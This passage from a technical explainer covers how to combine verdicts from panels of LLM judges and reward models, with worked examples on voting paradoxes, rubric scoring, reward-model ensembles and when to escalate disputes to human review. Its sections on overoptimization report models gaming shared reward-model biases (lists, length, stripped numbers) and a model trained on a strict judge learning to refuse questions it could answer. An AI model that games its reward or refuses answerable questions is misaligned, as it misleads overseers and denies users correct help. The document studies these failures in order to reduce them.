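With an order of priority, the panel settles the questions one at a time, and earlier decisions constrain later ones. Starting with the criteria gives the same result as voting on the criteria. If the panel starts with the conclusion and then takes accuracy, it decides that the answer is unacceptable but accurate, so it must find that policy forbids the answer, although two judges said the opposite. If it takes permission second instead, it must find the answer inaccurate. List and Pettit note that no claim is a natural starting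 point, and people often disagree about which should come first.

The nearest consistent set is the one that requires the fewest changes to the judges' verdicts. Adopting A's verdicts would require changing two of B's and two of C's, for a total of four. Adopting B's or C's would also require four changes, and finding the answer neither accurate nor permitted would require five. The three judges' own sets of verdicts therefore tie, so this method doesn't help the developer choose among them.

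Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins objected in 2012 that this method counts some disagreements twice. A and B differ about acceptability only because they differ about permission, so they have only one disagreement. If we count only changes to the criteria, A's set needs two changes and B's and C's need three each, so the answer is acceptable. Larger panels can also avoid the tie. Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, give an example with seven judges: three accept both criteria, two reject only the first, and two reject only the second. The nearest set accepts both criteria and needs 8 changes, while the next nearest sets need 10, although four of the seven judges reject the conclusion.

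A high enough supermajority requirement prevents contradictions. With k questions, the panel accepts a claim only if more than (k − 1)/k of the judges support it. Fewer than 1/k of the judges then reject each accepted claim, so at least one judge accepts them all. Since that judge is consistent, the accepted claims are consistent too. The example has three questions, so a claim needs more than two thirds of the votes, which means all three votes on a panel of three. A rubric with ten criteria and an overall verdict would require unanimity from any panel of up to 11 judges. It is usually more practical to use ordinary majorities and leave the questions open only when the majority verdicts contradict each other.

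Letting one judge settle disagreements is more attractive for AI panels than for human committees, because models aren't entitled to an equal say. The developer can give the deciding vote to the model with the best track record.

List and Pettit also consider restricting the verdicts the panel has to handle. Majority verdicts are always consistent if we can line up an odd number of judges so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end. The majority verdict is then always the middle judge's verdict. Judges can be lined up this way when they differ only in strictness, as the three in Microsoft's panel mostly did. Clearer criteria might also bring judges closer together, but agreement alone has limited value. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made LLM judges agree more with each other but not with people.

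### Which vote is more accurate

Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, calculated how often each vote would be right with 11 judges who err independently and are equally accurate on both criteria:

| Judge's accuracy on each criterion | Good answers accepted: vote on criteria | Good answers accepted: vote on conclusion | Answers with one fault accepted: vote on criteria | Answers with one fault accepted: vote on conclusion |
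|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56.8% | 16.6% | 18.6% | 2.8% |
| 75% | 93.3% | 66.5% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 0.03% | 0.02% |

Voting on the conclusion rejects many good answers because a judge normally has to be right about both criteria to accept one. A judge who is right 60% of the time on each criterion will accept only 36% of good answers. Hartmann and colleagues show that for a large panel to accept good answers reliably, the judges' accuracy must exceed 50% when they vote on the criteria, 62% when the panel adopts the nearest consistent set of verdicts, and 71% when they vote on the conclusion.

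The gap widens as a rubric gets longer. With ten required criteria, a large panel voting on the conclusion would accept good answers only if its judges were more than 93% accurate on each criterion. Three independent judges with 90% accuracy on each criterion would accept 75% of good answers by voting on the criteria, but only 28% by voting on the conclusion. Voting on the conclusion would also accept fewer answers with exactly one fault, 0.4% instead of 2.2%.

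The choice therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose good answers and answers with one fault are equally common. With 11 judges who are 75% accurate, voting on the criteria does less harm on average than voting on the conclusion, unless a false acceptance is more than about 11 times as harmful as a false rejection. Alabert and Farré also propose a compromise, which accepts an answer if the judges who accept both criteria outnumber those who reject accuracy and also outnumber those who reject permission. This rule does the least harm of the three on average when a false acceptance is between about 7 and 55 times as harmful as a false rejection.

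It also matters how many answers are good. The formulas of Bovens and Rabinowicz give these results for three judges who are right 80% of the time on each criterion:

| Share of answers that meet each criterion | Correct conclusions: vote on criteria | Correct conclusions: vote on conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| 50% | 90.1% | 89.1% |
| 90% | 82.3% | 74.8% |

Voting on the conclusion does slightly better when most answers are bad, partly because it benefits from lucky mistakes. Suppose an answer is accurate but policy forbids it. A judge who thinks it is inaccurate but permitted is wrong about both criteria and still correctly rejects it. Judges with 80% accuracy on each criterion would reject this answer 84% of the time. This includes the 64% of cases where they are right about both criteria, the 16% where they spot the policy violation but wrongly find the answer inaccurate,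 and the 4% where they get both criteria wrong.

If a correct conclusion counts only when the panel also gets both criteria right, voting on the criteria is always at least as good as voting on the conclusion. These three judges succeed 80% of the time when they vote on the criteria and 70% when they vote on the conclusion, whatever the share of good answers. Getting the reasons right matters if someone has to act on them, because a developer who corrects a nonexistent inaccuracy will leave the policy violation in place.

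A developer who knows the judges' accuracy can also apply Bayes' rule to the original split. On each criterion, two judges say yes and one says no. With 80% accuracy, a yes has a likelihood ratio of 4 and a no has a ratio of 1/4, so the three verdicts multiply the odds by 4. If half of all answers meet each criterion, the probability that this answer meets a given criterion rises to 0.8, and the probability that it meets both is 0.64. The probability that it meets both is 0.25 if 20% of answers meet each criterion, and 0.95 if 90% do. The judges' verdicts on the conclusion add no information, because they follow from the verdicts already counted.

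Hartmann and colleagues found that voting on the criteria was nearly as accurate as Bayes' rule in a typical case with 11 judges. They also found that it was fairly safe for the decision-maker to overestimate the panel's accuracy, because Bayes' rule then follows the majority on each criterion, but that underestimating it led to very unreliable conclusions.

All these figures assume independent judges, which LLM judges rarely are. Shared errors reduce the difference between the two votes, and there is no difference if the judges always give the same verdicts.

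### How rubric graders combine their items

Most rubrics award points for each criterion instead of requiring all of them, so the panel has to combine scores. In the example, A gives the answer full marks, while B and C each give it half. The mean score is 0.67 and the median is 0.5. If the panel instead takes a majority vote on each criterion and adds up the points, the answer gets full marks.

*DLawBench* (2026), which tests language models on legal consultations, uses the median when three judges have scored a metric, so that one unusually strict or lenient judge can't move the result much. When a judge comes from the same company as the model under test, the other two judges' scores are averaged instead. The paper also compares the median with the mean on 168,383 sets of three scores. On the two metrics that require the most professional judgment, using the mean would have changed more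 than half of the scores by over 0.05. Two of the headline results would have moved by about 0.04 on average, which is enough to reorder closely matched models. The comparison doesn't show which method is more accurate.

*CalibratedRubric* (2026) combines the judges' labels on each criterion, then computes a weighted score. Liu and colleagues instead have two judges each read the whole rubric and return one score, then combine the two scores. This takes fewer calls but hides which criteria the judges disagree about.

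Judges often disagree about single criteria. In *Autorubric* (2026), two judges graded reports from three AI research tools on 931 criteria each. They agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. If disagreements were independent and equally likely on every criterion, the judges would agree on every item of a ten-item rubric only 9% of the time. They agreed least on the optional criteria (74.2%), which carry the lowest weight.

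Weighted sums have a different problem, because strength on one criterion can make up for failure on another. An unsafe answer might pass because it is accurate and complete. Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, prevent this by turning a rubric into a fixed program before the judge receives any answers. The program might average accuracy and completeness, then cap the score if a separate check finds the answer unsafe. The judge, a language model, assesses each criterion, and ordinary code combines the results, so the judge can't skip the cap or apply it at the wrong point.

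Chen and colleagues tested this with a single judge, GPT-OSS-120B, on four datasets of answers rated from 1 to 5. The method exactly matched the reference score more often than a judge that read the rubric and gave a score directly, by 0.6 to 6.8 percentage points. It also beat a weighted sum on all four datasets. However, at least one of the simpler methods ranked the answers better on three of the four.

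Changing the weights seems to matter less than adding such limits. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of weighting all criteria equally, which makes a doubtful verdict on tone count as much as a near-certain one on length. But *From Structure to Validity* (2026) compared different ways of combining the same verdicts on the same criteria, and neither a new weighting scheme nor grouping the criteria into a hierarchy consistently improved the results. The paper concludes that the design of the criteria matters more. A developer can run the same test with little extra computation by saving every judge's verdict on every criterion and recomputing the scores under each rule.

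## Combining reward models during training

The rules described so far combine verdicts on existing outputs. In training, the combined score also influences which outputs the model produces next, so the model moves towards whatever the panel overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) attributes this problem to developers first estimating a reward from data and then optimizing a model against that estimate. True quality usually rises with the score at first, but if training continues long enough, the score often keeps rising while quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimization.

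### Why optimization finds the errors

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If the answers are equally good, this picks the one that the reward model overrates most. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate that if the errors in an ensemble's combined score are normally distributed with variance v, and any constant offset is ignored, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log n) on average.

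Averaging several reward models lowers v, which equals one model's error variance divided by the effective number of votes. When each model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the limits are:

| Answers to choose from | One reward model | Five, with error correlation 0.5 | Five, with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,024 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Five correlated models choosing among 1,024 answers have a higher limit than one model choosing among 16, so searching over more answers can cancel the benefit of adding models.

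Reinforcement learning changes the model itself instead of filtering its answers. Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known solution for maximizing this penalized reward. Ideal training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. If the reward model overrates an answer by 1 point, training therefore raises that answer's probability by a factor of exp(1/λ) relative to an equally good answer that is scored correctly. This factor is 2.7 when λ is 1, 55 when λ is 0.25, and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

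Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that as a developer averages more reward models from the same source, such as repeated training runs, the trained model's true reward approaches the level it would reach if trained on the average of all possible reward models from that source. This is the best achievable level if the reward models' errors cancel out. If the reward models share a bias, adding more of them only brings the result closer to that of training on the biased average.

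### Mean, minimum and variance-penalized scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways to turn the scores R₁, …, Rₖ into one reward:

- mean = (R₁ + … + Rₖ) / k
- minimum = the lowest of R₁, …, Rₖ
- variance-penalized score = mean − w × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and the developer chooses the weight w. Suppose that three reward models score three answers, and that the true quality is 2 for X and 1 for both Y and Z:

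| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| Y | 5.0, 1.0, 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.9 | 1.94 |
| Z | 4.1, 4.0, 3.9 | 4.00 | 3.9 | 4.00 |

Y has a higher mean score than X because one reward model scores Y far too high. A model trained on the mean would learn to write more answers like Y. The other two rules rank X higher, though the variance penalty does so only narrowly. If its weight were below about 0.08, the variance penalty would also rank Y higher.

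All three rules prefer Z to the other answers because the reward models all overrate it by about the same amount. A cleverer formula wouldn't help, because scores alone can't reveal an error that all the reward models share, as Afrin and Shihab prove. The same was true of judges who all favoured long answers. Scores of 4.1, 4.0 and 3.9 fit two explanations equally well: the answer has a quality of 4 and the models made small errors, or it has a quality of 1 and every model overrated it by about 3.

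The three rules are closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all of them from one formula,

combined score = −β log(average of exp(−Rᵢ / β))

The formula gives the mean when β is very large and the minimum when β is close to zero. In between, it gives roughly the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance, so a weight of 0.1 on the variance corresponds to a β of 5. With that β, the exact formula gives Y a score of 1.97, still just below X. The three rules therefore differ mostly in how cautious they are.

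Too much caution can penalize good answers. Suppose an excellent answer scores 6.0, 6.2 and 1.5 because the third reward model scores it wrongly. Its mean is 4.6 and its variance-penalized score is 4.1, both far above X, but its minimum is 1.5, which ranks it below X. Even when every reward model is right on average, the minimum of five independent scores is typically 1.2 standard deviations too low. This does no harm if it lowers all answers' scores equally. But reward models may disagree more about unusual answers, and using the minimum then steers training away from those answers even when they are good.

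### Differences in zero point and scale

Both cautious rules need scores with a common zero point, which reward models of the usual Bradley–Terry design often lack. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Helping or Herding?* that a model's zero point can even differ from one prompt to the next.

Suppose the first reward model in the example gives every answer to this prompt 5 points less, so that X gets −3.0 and Y gets 0. It still scores Y 3 points above X, and Y's lead in the mean score is also unchanged. But the minimum score is now −3.0 for X and 0 for Y, so taking the minimum now selects Y instead of X. The variance penalty also switches the choice to Y, with scores of −0.22 for X and 0.61 for Y. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small term to each reward model's training objective, which pulls the sum of the two scores in every pair towards zero.

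The scale of the scores also matters. If one reward model spreads its scores twice as widely as the others, it has twice the influence on the mean. If all the scores double, the mean doubles but the variance quadruples, so a weight of 0.1 on the variance has the effect that 0.2 had before. Afrin and Shihab put the models on a common scale by subtracting each one's average score and dividing by a measure of its spread, using data kept apart from training. They warn that applying the same correction to every prompt may not remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt.

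### The first experiments with language models

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a simulation where they could measure the true reward. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgment and labelled pairs of answers. The researchers then trained five much smaller reward models on those labels. The five used the same data and the same pretrained model, and differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the data. In half the experiments, the researchers also reversed 25% of the labels, because people often disagree about which answer is better.

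With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) beat the average single reward model. They raised true reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

The panel was less effective under reinforcement learning, where the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which limited its performance. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Panels of four and five performed about equally well, and noticeably better than panels of three.

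Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, reached a less optimistic conclusion using preferences from real people. They pretrained the same language model five times, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. These models were almost equally accurate on held-out data similar to their training data, yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

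Panels whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than panels whose members differed only in fine-tuning. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, best-of-n sampling with the mean of five scores produced summaries that beat the starting model's this often, as judged by a larger reward model:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five that differ only in fine-tuning | 87.3% |
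| Five that differ in pretraining | 90.0% |

The choice of rule mattered less. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum did worse overall than the alternatives. The most cautious rules slightly outperformed the mean only with the smaller reward models on the summarizing task. Together with Coste's results, this suggests that cautious rules help mainly when individual reward models are noisy.

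None of these panels prevented the kind of error Z shows. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Training for good summaries doubled their length. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and stripped out numbers, an easy way to avoid mistakes. Every member of the panel rewarded these changes. The researchers suggest that training pushes the model towards outputs unlike any in the preference data, and that the reward models all misjudge these outputs in the same direction.

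They found more overoptimization when they evaluated with a separate language model that had not seen the preference data than with the larger reward model, which was trained on the same data as the panel.

### LLM judges as rewards

Panels of LLM judges have the same weakness, even when their members come from different developers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems without an answer key. The reward was the average log-probability that four models gave to "yes" when asked to evaluate a solution. The four were the model in training and three fixed models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. The averaged reward was smoother than the reward from a single evaluator. Accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell while the reward continued to rise.

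Judges can also share a tendency to underrate good answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. A Qwen judge at its default setting accepted so many wrong answers that the models rarely said "I don't know", so Yue and Vance also tested stricter settings.

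At the strictest setting, the Qwen judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic. After training, a Llama model refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals that it had previously answered correctly. When Yue and Vance prevented it from saying "I don't know", 94% of its answers to the refused questions were right, so it had not forgotten the answers. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the problem, because equally strict training with random rejections made models abstain about as often, but on other questions.

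A majority vote didn't solve this. When one of four judges from different developers rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges, set to the same strictness, rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the trained models then refused to name 85% to 95% of the capitals they had known. Taking the minimum score protects against judges that overrate bad answers, but it would probably do worse here because any one judge could reject a good answer.

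In this case, the model's own earlier answers were a better guide than the panel. Yue and Vance sampled many answers to each question from the model before training, then rewarded it during training for giving the most common answer, or for abstaining when the samples disagreed. On new questions, this did almost as well as training with the answer key and preserved about nine-tenths of the capitals. The method depends on the model already knowing most of the answers, so it would not correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

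A developer could also use several rubrics with one judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. The bias, such as a preference for long or self-assured answers, depends on the answer but not on the rubric. If this is right, averaging over several rubrics reduces the noise but not the bias, which the model can still exploit. *UMM-RM* (2025) makes a similar point about PIRA, a method that averages one reward model's scores over several evaluation instructions.

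### Ten reward models trained alike

Disagreement among similar reward models can be large without revealing much about quality. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and compared their scores on a 20-point scale. The median variance for preferred answers was 3.8 on a set of chat questions, or a standard deviation of about 2 points, and 5.1 on safety questions.

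Much of this variation comes from differences in zero point. On reasoning questions, the variance of the scores averaged 4.71, but the variance of the gap between the preferred and rejected answers averaged only 0.09. The ten models gave scores at different levels but with almost the same gap between the two answers. On chat questions, the variance of the gap was higher, averaging 2.37. Developers can therefore measure real disagreement better by comparing the gaps as well as the scores.

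The ten models are also not fully separate, because they are ten final layers attached to a single frozen language model. If that language model represents a good and a bad answer in the same way, all ten layers will fail to distinguish them, and the variance among their scores will not reveal the error.

Banerjee and colleagues then tested two uses of the variance in reinforcement learning, with a panel of 20 final layers on a different model. Each training run used one member's score as the reward and the other 19 to estimate the variance. One method subtracted 0.1 times the variance from the reward, as in the rule above. The other subtracted an average reward and divided the result by the variance, so that uncertain scores had less influence in either direction. The table shows how often the trained model ended up no better than the starting model, according to a separate reward model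 based on human preferences:

| Trained model | Limit on KL divergence | Plain reward | Minus 0.1 × variance | Divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.5 | 15.5% | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8 | 37.8% | 37.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 | 27.7% | 26.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 64.3% | 62.3% | 4.7% |

Subtracting the variance made almost no difference, while dividing by it greatly reduced the risk of the model getting worse, especially when the model could move far from its starting point. This doesn't directly contradict the results of Coste and colleagues, who subtracted the variance from the panel's mean, not from one member's score. The Qwen figures are less certain than they look because the paper gives conflicting counts of the runs behind them. A low risk of getting worse also doesn't guarantee a large improvement.

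Dividing by the variance would multiply X's influence by 150 in the earlier example, because X's variance is only 0.007. To prevent such extreme weights, Banerjee and colleagues set a minimum variance. The variance estimate is also less reliable with few members. With only five, the risk for Qwen at the loosest limit rose from 4.7% to 14.5%, still far below the 74% for the plain reward. In a separate simulation, using a variance estimated from three members gave worse results than ignoring the variance.

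In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), the same researchers tried a related method that makes the KL penalty stronger where the reward is more uncertain. Using a panel of ten reward models, they did 80 training runs of GPT-2 with this method and 80 with ordinary training. With ordinary training, 29% of runs ended with a lower reward than the starting model, compared with 5% with the new method. The average reward was about the same. They also trained a Mistral model with Gemini 2.0 Flash in place of the panel, prompting Gemini to give a range of scores for each answer. The share of runs that ended below the starting model's reward fell from 36% to 7%. But the researchers defined the true reward as the midpoint of Gemini's range, so this test could not detect bias in Gemini's scores.

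### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

Running five full reward models on every output takes about five times as much compute as running one. Developers can reduce this by giving the models a shared base with separate final layers, as Banerjee and colleagues did. *UMM-RM* describes a comparison in which giving each model a small set of trainable additions worked better against overoptimization than using separate final layers.

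An alternative that requires less computation is to average the reward models' weights (their numerical parameters). The developer fine-tunes several copies of one pretrained model under different conditions, averages each parameter across the copies, and scores outputs with the resulting model. Ramé and colleagues proposed this for reward models in 2024. According to *UMM-RM*, weight averaging makes scores more reliable on outputs unlike the training data.

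Weight averaging loses some of a panel's advantages. The copies must have the same architecture, and the method normally works only when they start from the same pretrained weights. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that research on the method covers only reward models that differ in fine-tuning, which their own results suggest are the least diverse. The merged model also returns a single score, so a developer who used it on an answer like Y couldn't tell that the original models disagreed. Weight averaging is a reasonable way to reduce noise with little compute, but it can't replace a panel when the developer wants to use the disagreements.

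### Fresh labels for disputed pairs

Developers can also use disagreement among reward models to choose which pairs of answers people should label next, then retrain the models on the new labels. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this on pairs of summaries that people had already compared. The method could use 4,096 of about 93,000 existing labels. Choosing the pairs on which a panel of reward models disagreed most produced a reward model no better than choosing pairs at random did.

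This is probably because disagreement predicted error poorly. In a separate test with known label probabilities, the rank correlation between the panel's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspect that their reward models were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, which fits what Eisenstein and colleagues later found. The approach had worked better in an earlier study by Christiano and colleagues, helping on about three-quarters of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games. Gleave and Irving also chose from existing pairs, and newly written ones might have improved the reward models more.

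Disputed pairs would leave out answers like Z, which cause no disagreement. As with unanimous votes, a developer also needs to check some outputs the panel agrees on, particularly high-scoring ones taken from the model during training. If a reviewer finds that Z deserves a 1, retraining the panel on that label can correct an error that no combining rule could reveal. Coste and colleagues kept their reward models fixed during training, and left open whether panels would bring similar gains when developers regularly retrain them on new human labels.

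A stronger model can supply some of these labels more cheaply than people, but its mistakes distort the measured correlation between the reward models' errors. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in such a reference look the same as errors that all the reward models share. If the reward models have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the reference has independent errors with a variance of 0.5, the reward models' errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.33. Comparing the panel with two references removes this distortion if the references' errors are unrelated, as with an exact test of the answer and a judge from outside the panel.

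## Deciding when to escalate a disagreement

In the running example, a review carries a loss of 3, allowing a harmful change a loss of 100, and blocking a harmless one a loss of 10. The rules for combining the reports of A, B and C gave probabilities of harm from about 0.5 to above 0.99, and a review lowers the total expected loss in only part of that range.

### When a review pays for itself

If p is the probability of harm, allowing the change has an expected loss of 100p and blocking it has an expected loss of 10(1 − p). Sending it to a reviewer who is always right has a loss of 3 whatever p is. Review is therefore better than allowing when p is above 3/100 = 0.03, and better than blocking when p is below 1 − 3/10 = 0.70. C. K. Chow developed this kind of rule for character recognition in 1957, and in 1970 he analysed the trade-off between making errors and rejecting inputs. *A Connection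 Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) generalises the rule to any measure of loss, so that a system should decline to answer when the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from declining.

| How the developer combined the reports | Probability of harm | Cost of blocking | Cost of a perfect review | Cost if the reviewer errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
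| Linear pool | 0.633 | 3.67 | 3 | 6.35 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.675 | 3.25 | 3 | 6.54 |
| Bayes' rule, with B copying A | 0.90 | 1.00 | 3 | 7.55 |

With a perfect reviewer, the developer should escalate the change after using either pool, and block it in the last row. The decision is close for both pools because escalating reduces the expected loss by less than 1 unit. The reduction would be largest at a probability of 0.091, where allowing and blocking both have an expected loss of 9.1. If the review itself added more than 9.1 to the loss, escalating would never be worthwhile.

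The exact probability matters only near the two thresholds. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of a threshold the probability is on. If a panel reports 0.99 when it should report 0.80, no harm results because both mean "block", but reporting 0.02 instead of 0.05 lets through changes that somebody should have checked.

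Panels do make such errors, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is unsuitable when the confidence scores are only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) recommends a separate threshold for each class in that case. For code changes, a developer could try many pairs of thresholds on past changes with known outcomes and keep the pair with the lowest total cost, even if that pair isn't 0.03 and 0.70.

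A belief interval may be too wide to show whether to escalate. Yager's rule left the probability of harm between 0.099 and 0.991, which rules out allowing the change but leaves both blocking and escalating as options. A cautious developer could compare the worst cases and escalate, since blocking could cost as much as 9.0 and a perfect review costs 3.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

If the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time on harmful and harmless changes alike, the expected loss from a review is 3 + 0.05 × (100p + 10(1 − p)). In the running example, where p = 0.633, this is 6.35, compared with 3.67 for blocking, so blocking is better than escalating. Review is now the best option only when p is between 0.037 and 0.45. For escalation to be better in the running example, the reviewer would have to be wrong less than 1% of the time.

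Nearly all of the extra loss comes from harmful changes that the reviewer misses. If the reviewer never missed a harmful change but rejected 5% of harmless ones, the loss would be only 3.18, and escalation would still be worthwhile.

A review is also pointless if its result can't change the decision. When a reviewer with a 5% error rate finds a change harmless, the odds of harm fall by a factor of 19, assuming the reviewer's errors are independent of the panel's. That would lower the logarithmic pool's probability of harm from 0.675 to 0.099. Blocking has the lower expected loss whenever that probability is above 0.091, so the developer should block the change whatever the reviewer finds.

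An error rate of 5% is realistic even for careful experts. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers trained in logic checked whether formulas correctly translated English text. Before discussing their verdicts, they disagreed on 9.1% of the formulas in one dataset. If they were equally accurate and erred independently, each was wrong about 4.8% of the time. The testers in Anthropic's study did much worse, refusing only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Review by someone that inaccurate is never the best choice, whatever the probability of harm.

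### Disagreement is not the same as doubt

A split panel can leave little doubt. If A and B make independent errors, Bayes' rule puts the probability of harm at 0.9986 despite C's dissent, and blocking has an expected cost of about 0.01. Three overseers that all report 0.4 agree perfectly, but blocking then has an expected cost of 6, so a review would be worthwhile. Confident agreement can also mislead. Kohli's nine judges provided only about as much evidence as two independent votes, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. If a panel's unanimous "harmless" verdicts were wrong 5% of the time, allowing those changes would cost 5 on average, more than a review would.

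The table compares three possible triggers for escalation. The dissent column treats any report above 0.5 as a vote for "harmful". The conflict mass comes from treating each report as a mass function that assigns no mass to "unknown". The last column gives the action with the lowest expected loss, assuming that the reviewer is perfect and the logarithmic pool is right.

| Reports | Any dissent? | Conflict mass | Pooled probability | Cheapest action |
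|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | Yes | 0.91 | 0.675 | Review |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.79 | Block |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | No | 0.72 | 0.40 | Review |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.3 | No | 0.33 | 0.05 | Review |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | No | 0.06 | 0.02 | Allow |

Escalating on any dissent would waste a review on the second panel and miss the third and fourth, which need one. No threshold on the conflict mass gives the right action in every row either, because the second panel has twice the conflict mass of the fourth but needs no review. The pooled probability works better because it can be weighed against the costs, but its reliability depends on how well it is calibrated.

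When overseers return only labels, a developer might escalate if the vote is close. For independent judges of equal accuracy, the strength of the evidence depends only on the margin, so a 5–4 vote is worth as much as a 2–1 vote. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and 10% of changes are harmful. After a 2–1 vote for "harmful", the probability of harm is 0.31, so the change should go to review. After a 2–1 vote for "harmless", it is 0.027, which is just low enough to allow the change. The lone "harmful" vote can be ignored only because the judges are independent and harm is fairly rare. If the judges were 78% accurate, the same vote would send the change to review.

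### What a single dissent is worth

Escalating every decision that isn't unanimous also creates more work as the panel grows. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents design software specifications, each of 39,698 decisions received nine LLM judgments, which were unanimous for 85.8% of the decisions. Escalating the rest would mean about 5,600 reviews. Any two of the judgments differed on 5.9% of decisions on average, so a panel of two would have required less than half as many reviews.

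*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) shows what such a trigger catches and what its drawbacks are. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini) checked factual claims against a set of evidence and labeled each claim "supported", "refuted", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but added a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The dataset labels the claim "conflicting", but the panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

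The majority vote wrongly took a side on 28 of the 150 claims labeled "conflicting". Xu had all three judges' votes for 27 of these. In 14 of the 27, the judges were unanimous, so escalating when judges disagreed could not have caught the error. In the other 13, one judge declined to take a side and the other two outvoted it.

When one judge's "conflicting" verdict was enough to return "conflicting", the wrong commitments fell from 28 to 15, but accuracy on 100 claims with one-sided evidence also fell, from 78% to 67%. The gain and loss look about equal only because Xu deliberately included many conflicting claims. In the dataset's development set, 38 of 500 claims are conflicting and 427 are one-sided. With that mix, the rule would lose roughly 14 correct verdicts for every wrong commitment it prevented. If a "conflicting" verdict sends the claim to a reviewer, those lost verdicts become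 extra reviews rather than errors. At 3 units each, about 15 reviews total 45 units, which is worth spending to prevent a 100-unit error but not a 10-unit one.

Using confidence as the trigger was slightly worse than deferring to any dissent, in both wrong commitments and accuracy. Accepting a side only when the judges' average confidence was at least 0.90 led to 16 wrong commitments and 65% accuracy. Average confidence was 0.90 for the wrong commitments and 0.93 for the correct ones.

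Asking overseers directly whether the evidence conflicts seems more promising. Xu asked newer models, in a fresh context, whether the evidence contained both real support and real refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. They answered yes for only 7.5% and 11.6%, respectively, of the one-sided claims they had judged correctly. Two other models often failed to recognise conflicts they had reported earlier, so the question would need testing for each overseer. Xu planned an independent human check of the "conflicting" labels but did not complete it.

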